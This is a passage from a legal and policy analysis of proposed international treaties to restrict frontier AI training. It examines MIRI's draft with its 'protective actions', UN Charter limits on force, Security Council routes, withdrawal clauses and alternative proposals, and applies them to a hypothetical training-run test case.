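As a last step, Article XII allows "protective actions", which include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips, and military strikes on hardware. Any party may take them on credible evidence that a state or company, inside or outside the agreement, is building superintelligence or is about to. The actions must be necessary and proportionate, and must come after other measures except in an emergency. The attacker must announce what it is targeting and when it will stop, and may not use the action to seize territory or change a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

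The council reviews these actions, but the draft doesn't require its approval beforehand, so one government could decide alone to attack. The evidence requirement is also weaker than it sounds, because the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Training an ordinary chatbot with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP without authorisation would count, although the limit is deliberately below the level that Scher and colleagues considered dangerous.

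### Why MIRI wants the ban to apply everywhere

If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, an agreement that nearly every country obeyed could still fail completely. MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that a data centre in Iceland would be as dangerous to an American as one nearby. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developers would probably need a couple of years. A partial halt could also increase the danger by giving the lead to whoever was least worried about it.

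Yudkowsky argues that a clear threat would make the use of force less likely. If North Korea built an unmonitored data centre, he would have diplomats warn its government to shut the site down or see it destroyed with conventional weapons. He says wars have often started because one government failed to predict that another would fight.

The argument depends on how likely a particular training run is to be catastrophic. Scher and colleagues repeatedly cite a 10% chance of human extinction, but that figure is for AI development as a whole. Someone could accept it and still think that destroying one data centre would reduce the risk too little to justify a possible war. Someone who thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and that nobody can tell in advance which run would produce it, will tolerate much more danger to prevent each run.

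### Force and sabotage under the UN Charter

The measures in the draft have very different legal foundations when members use them against a non-party.

| Measure | Legal basis without the non-party's consent |
|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips, barring AI services, refusing visas | Each member's control over its own territory, within the limits of trade law |
| Punishing a member's own nationals and companies | Nationality |
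| Cyber sabotage that does not amount to force | Doubtful, unless the non-party broke some other duty first |
| Seizing or destroying chips in the non-party | Security Council authorisation, or self-defence against an armed attack |

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits "the threat or use of force" (quoted in Carayannis and Draper, 2022, *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*). Because the ban includes threats, Yudkowsky's warning to North Korea could be unlawful even if nobody launched a missile. *Attacking Big Data*, from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, lists three lawful grounds for using force: the target state's consent, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack.

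The draft relies on self-defence, which Article 51 of the Charter preserves "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may act before an imminent attack occurs. But a training run is not an attack in any ordinary sense. The developer would probably want to sell a product, and the catastrophe that MIRI fears would be an accident. Scher and colleagues answer that such a threat could develop too fast for anyone to wait before acting. Accepting their argument would extend self-defence from attacks to dangerous accidents, and other governments could use the same reasoning against a risky laboratory or nuclear reactor.

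Precedents cited for acting against AI projects outside a coalition include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that states sometimes act this way, but not that the law allows it. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor as a clear violation of the UN Charter.

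Members might have a better legal case for acting against one another than against outsiders, because accepting Article XII of the agreement is arguably advance consent to protective actions. However, a government could try to revoke that consent just before an attack. A non-party has given no consent, and the UN Charter prevails over other treaties if they conflict. Article XII also allows action against outsiders whose projects violate the agreement, but an outsider can't violate an agreement that doesn't bind it.

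International law allows a state to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make another state stop breaking the law. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility require countermeasures to be proportionate and rule out force. Members could use them against a party that let its companies break the agreement's ban, but would struggle to justify them against a non-party, which has no duty to follow the agreement. Countermeasures against a non-party might become available if courts extended to AI the customary duty to assess cross-border environmental risks, since a state that ignored that duty would be breaking the law.

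Some sabotage may not amount to force. The Lieber Institute's lawyers think data poisoning, or corrupting the data a model learns from, is unlikely to qualify as force. It could still violate the other state's sovereignty. An attack that physically destroyed chips would be much closer to force.

The draft's trade measures and rules for nationals have a sound basis, but its claimed right to attack does not. Scher and colleagues point out that no agreement can prevent a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. That is a realistic prediction, but it doesn't give the coalition jurisdiction.

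### A binding Security Council resolution

The UN Security Council could bind a non-party without asking for its consent again, because every UN member agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. It has made general rules this way before. In April 2004 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to prohibit terrorists and other non-state actors from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials. The resolution binds India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

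A similar resolution could require every state to ban unlicensed training above a set threshold. The Council would first have to decide that such training threatened international peace, a judgment over which it has wide discretion. It could act in weeks if its members agreed.

An AI resolution modeled too closely on Resolution 1540 would leave a large gap. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as someone acting without any state's lawful authority, so under the same definition a government could exempt a developer by giving it a permit. The AI resolution would have to cover all developers. Governments found it easy to condemn terrorists with nuclear weapons, but many of them want their companies to build advanced AI, so this resolution would probably meet more resistance.

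A Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States or China could therefore block any rule that constrained its own companies or a friendly government. If both had already agreed to lead a coalition, the remaining vetoes would belong to Britain, France and Russia, which might demand seats on the coalition's council in return for not using them. Resolution 1540 does not authorise force, so an AI resolution modelled on it would need a second vote, subject to the same vetoes, before anyone could attack a state that ignored it.

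Critics of Resolution 1540 objected that 15 states should not legislate for the whole world. The objection would be stronger against a threshold that changed every few months. Ten of those 15 states are elected, which gives other states more of a voice than they would have in MIRI's council.

### Great-power privilege and escalation

MIRI's proposed ban is itself fairly even-handed. The United States and China would give up the most because they would stop their own frontier training, whereas the nuclear powers kept their weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the two countries would still be privileged, because they would control amendments, inspections and decisions about who had broken the rules. A government in Brazil or Nigeria might reasonably ask why its universities needed permission from both.

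An attack on a data centre could also start a wider conflict. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, in retaliation for the US-Israeli campaign against Iran. Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, calls this the first deliberate physical attack on private-sector data centres, and reports that Iran then published a list of dozens more belonging to American companies. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) describes outages at banks in the Emirates. The promise not to retaliate would bind only the draft's members, so an outsider could respond by striking members' data centres, and members with many of them would have the most to lose.

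A coalition might also act on wrong evidence. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that inspectors never found, and a training run is much harder to identify from outside than a weapons factory.

Some strategists expect states to sabotage each other's AI projects whether or not they have signed an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Any state that tried to dominate through AI would expect its rivals to disable its project first. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND research institute object that such threats are "unilateral and coercive", while AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* justifies them as self-defence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers this arrangement stable only if each side can see and stop what the others are building.

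The best argument for writing protective actions into an agreement seems to be that, if states will sabotage AI projects anyway, a treaty that limits sabotage could make it rarer and more predictable. But such a treaty could also make governments that would otherwise have hesitated feel entitled to attack.

### Withdrawal as a late opt-out

Under Article XV of the draft, a party that cannot refuse inspections or amendments may still withdraw, on the same ground as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty but with 12 months' notice. During that year, it must send its large groups of AI chips and its chipmaking machines to places the council approves, or make them permanently unusable. After withdrawing, it can still face protective actions if it tries to build superintelligence.

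This would close the loophole that North Korea used when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear technology. To leave, a country with the test case's 100,000 chips would have to give up hardware worth about $3 billion at the price assumed earlier.

The clause would work best against weak states. The United States seems very unlikely to dismantle most of the world's AI computing capacity in order to withdraw, and the other members could hardly bomb it for refusing. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. These would not depend on anyone's willingness to start a war, though governments might find them harder to accept when joining.

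Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a notice period of only four months. In Finke's scenario, China and the NATO countries have agreed to cap training compute and cannot switch off each other's chips. A country outside the agreement then obtains enough chips to train at the cap and starts to build a data centre. The members need to be free of the cap before that country overtakes them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so Finke sets the notice period to match.

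This timing works only if the members detect the construction quickly. If they gave notice two months after construction began, the outsider could finish building in month four and complete a 29-day run in month five, while the members remained bound until month six. Construction could also become faster, as Finke acknowledges.

Finke's short notice period protects a state that leaves because others are catching up, while MIRI's one-year period protects everyone else from a departing member. A short period makes sense if the coalition cannot stop outsiders. If it can, the main danger comes from its own members, and a year is safer. Finke similarly would drop the withdrawal clause altogether if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

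Other agreements, most of which Finke also surveys, vary widely.

| Agreement | Notice | Other conditions for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | Extraordinary circumstances |
| US-Soviet arms reduction treaty (START), 1991 | 6 months | Extraordinary events |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 12 months | Extraordinary events, and no exit during an armed conflict involving that state |
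| MIRI's draft | 12 months | Extraordinary events, and removal or disabling of chips |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | 2 years | None, but one state's notice ended the treaty |

Members could sometimes leave a treaty even if it had no withdrawal clause. Article 56 of the Vienna Convention normally forbids this, but Article 62 makes an exception for some fundamental and unforeseen changes of circumstances. Finke thinks an outsider's sudden progress could qualify. The drafters could weaken that argument by discussing the possibility in the treaty, which would show that they had foreseen it.

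Finke's agreement would also expire after five years unless the parties agreed on conditions for relaxing the cap or extended it for two more years. A state that could wait for it to expire would get out without having to claim an emergency.

### A project that begins with nine countries

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note its author describes as work in progress, also proposes restricting training by outsiders, in this case so that a group of governments could build advanced AI together. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

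The proposed AI project would follow the model of Intelsat, the satellite organisation that a small group of countries founded in 1964 and others joined later. Its founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which have important roles in making chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would need the project's approval to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit.

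The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

Countries would not have to join. A non-member would be "in good standing" if it could show that it had not trained above the limit without permission and had not attacked members. It would then get access to some of the project's models, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Non-members that were not in good standing could not trade in AI with members.

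This puts no duty on outsiders, so most of it fits easily with Article 34. The promise about sovereignty is the exception, because the UN Charter already protects every state from forcible interference. Offering that protection as a reward implies that a country not in good standing might lose it.

Forethought admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but doubts that a broader one is feasible. It prefers this design to a UN-led project partly because a stalemate in the Security Council would be less likely to block it. The design is more unfair than MIRI's draft because its members would ask outsiders to stop so that they themselves could build the technology first. Under MIRI's draft, members would also give up what they denied to others.

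### A conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would allow large training runs if they passed safety checks. National AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and audit models above it at intervals during training. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the member states would have to make sure development paused. The rules would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, with no exemption for an international project like Forethought's.

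Each member would remain responsible for enforcement, and the treaty contains nothing like the protective actions in MIRI's draft. Scholefield and colleagues think trade and a share of AI's benefits are the most promising incentives for outsiders to join, and that the treaty would need the United States and China to be effective. The treaty is much easier to reconcile with international law than MIRI's draft, but if a determined country stayed out, the members could only bargain with it.

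### The test case under MIRI's draft

If A, C and D joined MIRI's agreement and B did not, C could no longer sell AI chips to B without special permission, so the run could happen only if B had already bought its 100,000 chips. The company would pass the 10²² FLOP threshold after about four minutes of training and the 10²⁴ limit after seven hours, and the finished run would use a hundred times the compute that limit allows.

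Intelligence agencies would probably know about a data centre of this size, but they might not know what it was computing. If B were a party, it would have 36 hours to acknowledge another party's concern, five days to explain, and 24 hours to admit inspectors once the council had called for an inspection. If the council acted quickly, that would leave about three weeks to stop the run. As a non-party, B could ignore these deadlines.

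The members' best option would be to act through A, which could order its company to stop. If the company obeyed, nobody would need to act inside B's territory. If the company moved its staff and money to B first, the members could bar its products and impose sanctions, but these measures would probably take longer than 29 days to work.

Any of A, C or D could then claim a right under Article XII to sabotage the data centre, but would find it very hard to justify this as self-defence. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is on the scale of the leading models of 2026, which people around the world already use, so it would be hard to show that this run was about to cause a catastrophe. Better algorithms could make the resulting model more dangerous, but the attacker would need evidence of that.

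The members could lawfully stop the run if C had sold the chips with a remote off switch and B had accepted the switch as a condition of sale. The draft already lists such switches among its methods for monitoring members' chips.

The other two proposals would treat the same run more leniently. The run is a tenth of Forethought's limit, so B would stay in good standing. Under the conditional treaty, A's safety institute could require the company to give it periodic remote access to the model, without sending anyone to B. A would have to order a pause only if the institute found an unacceptable risk.
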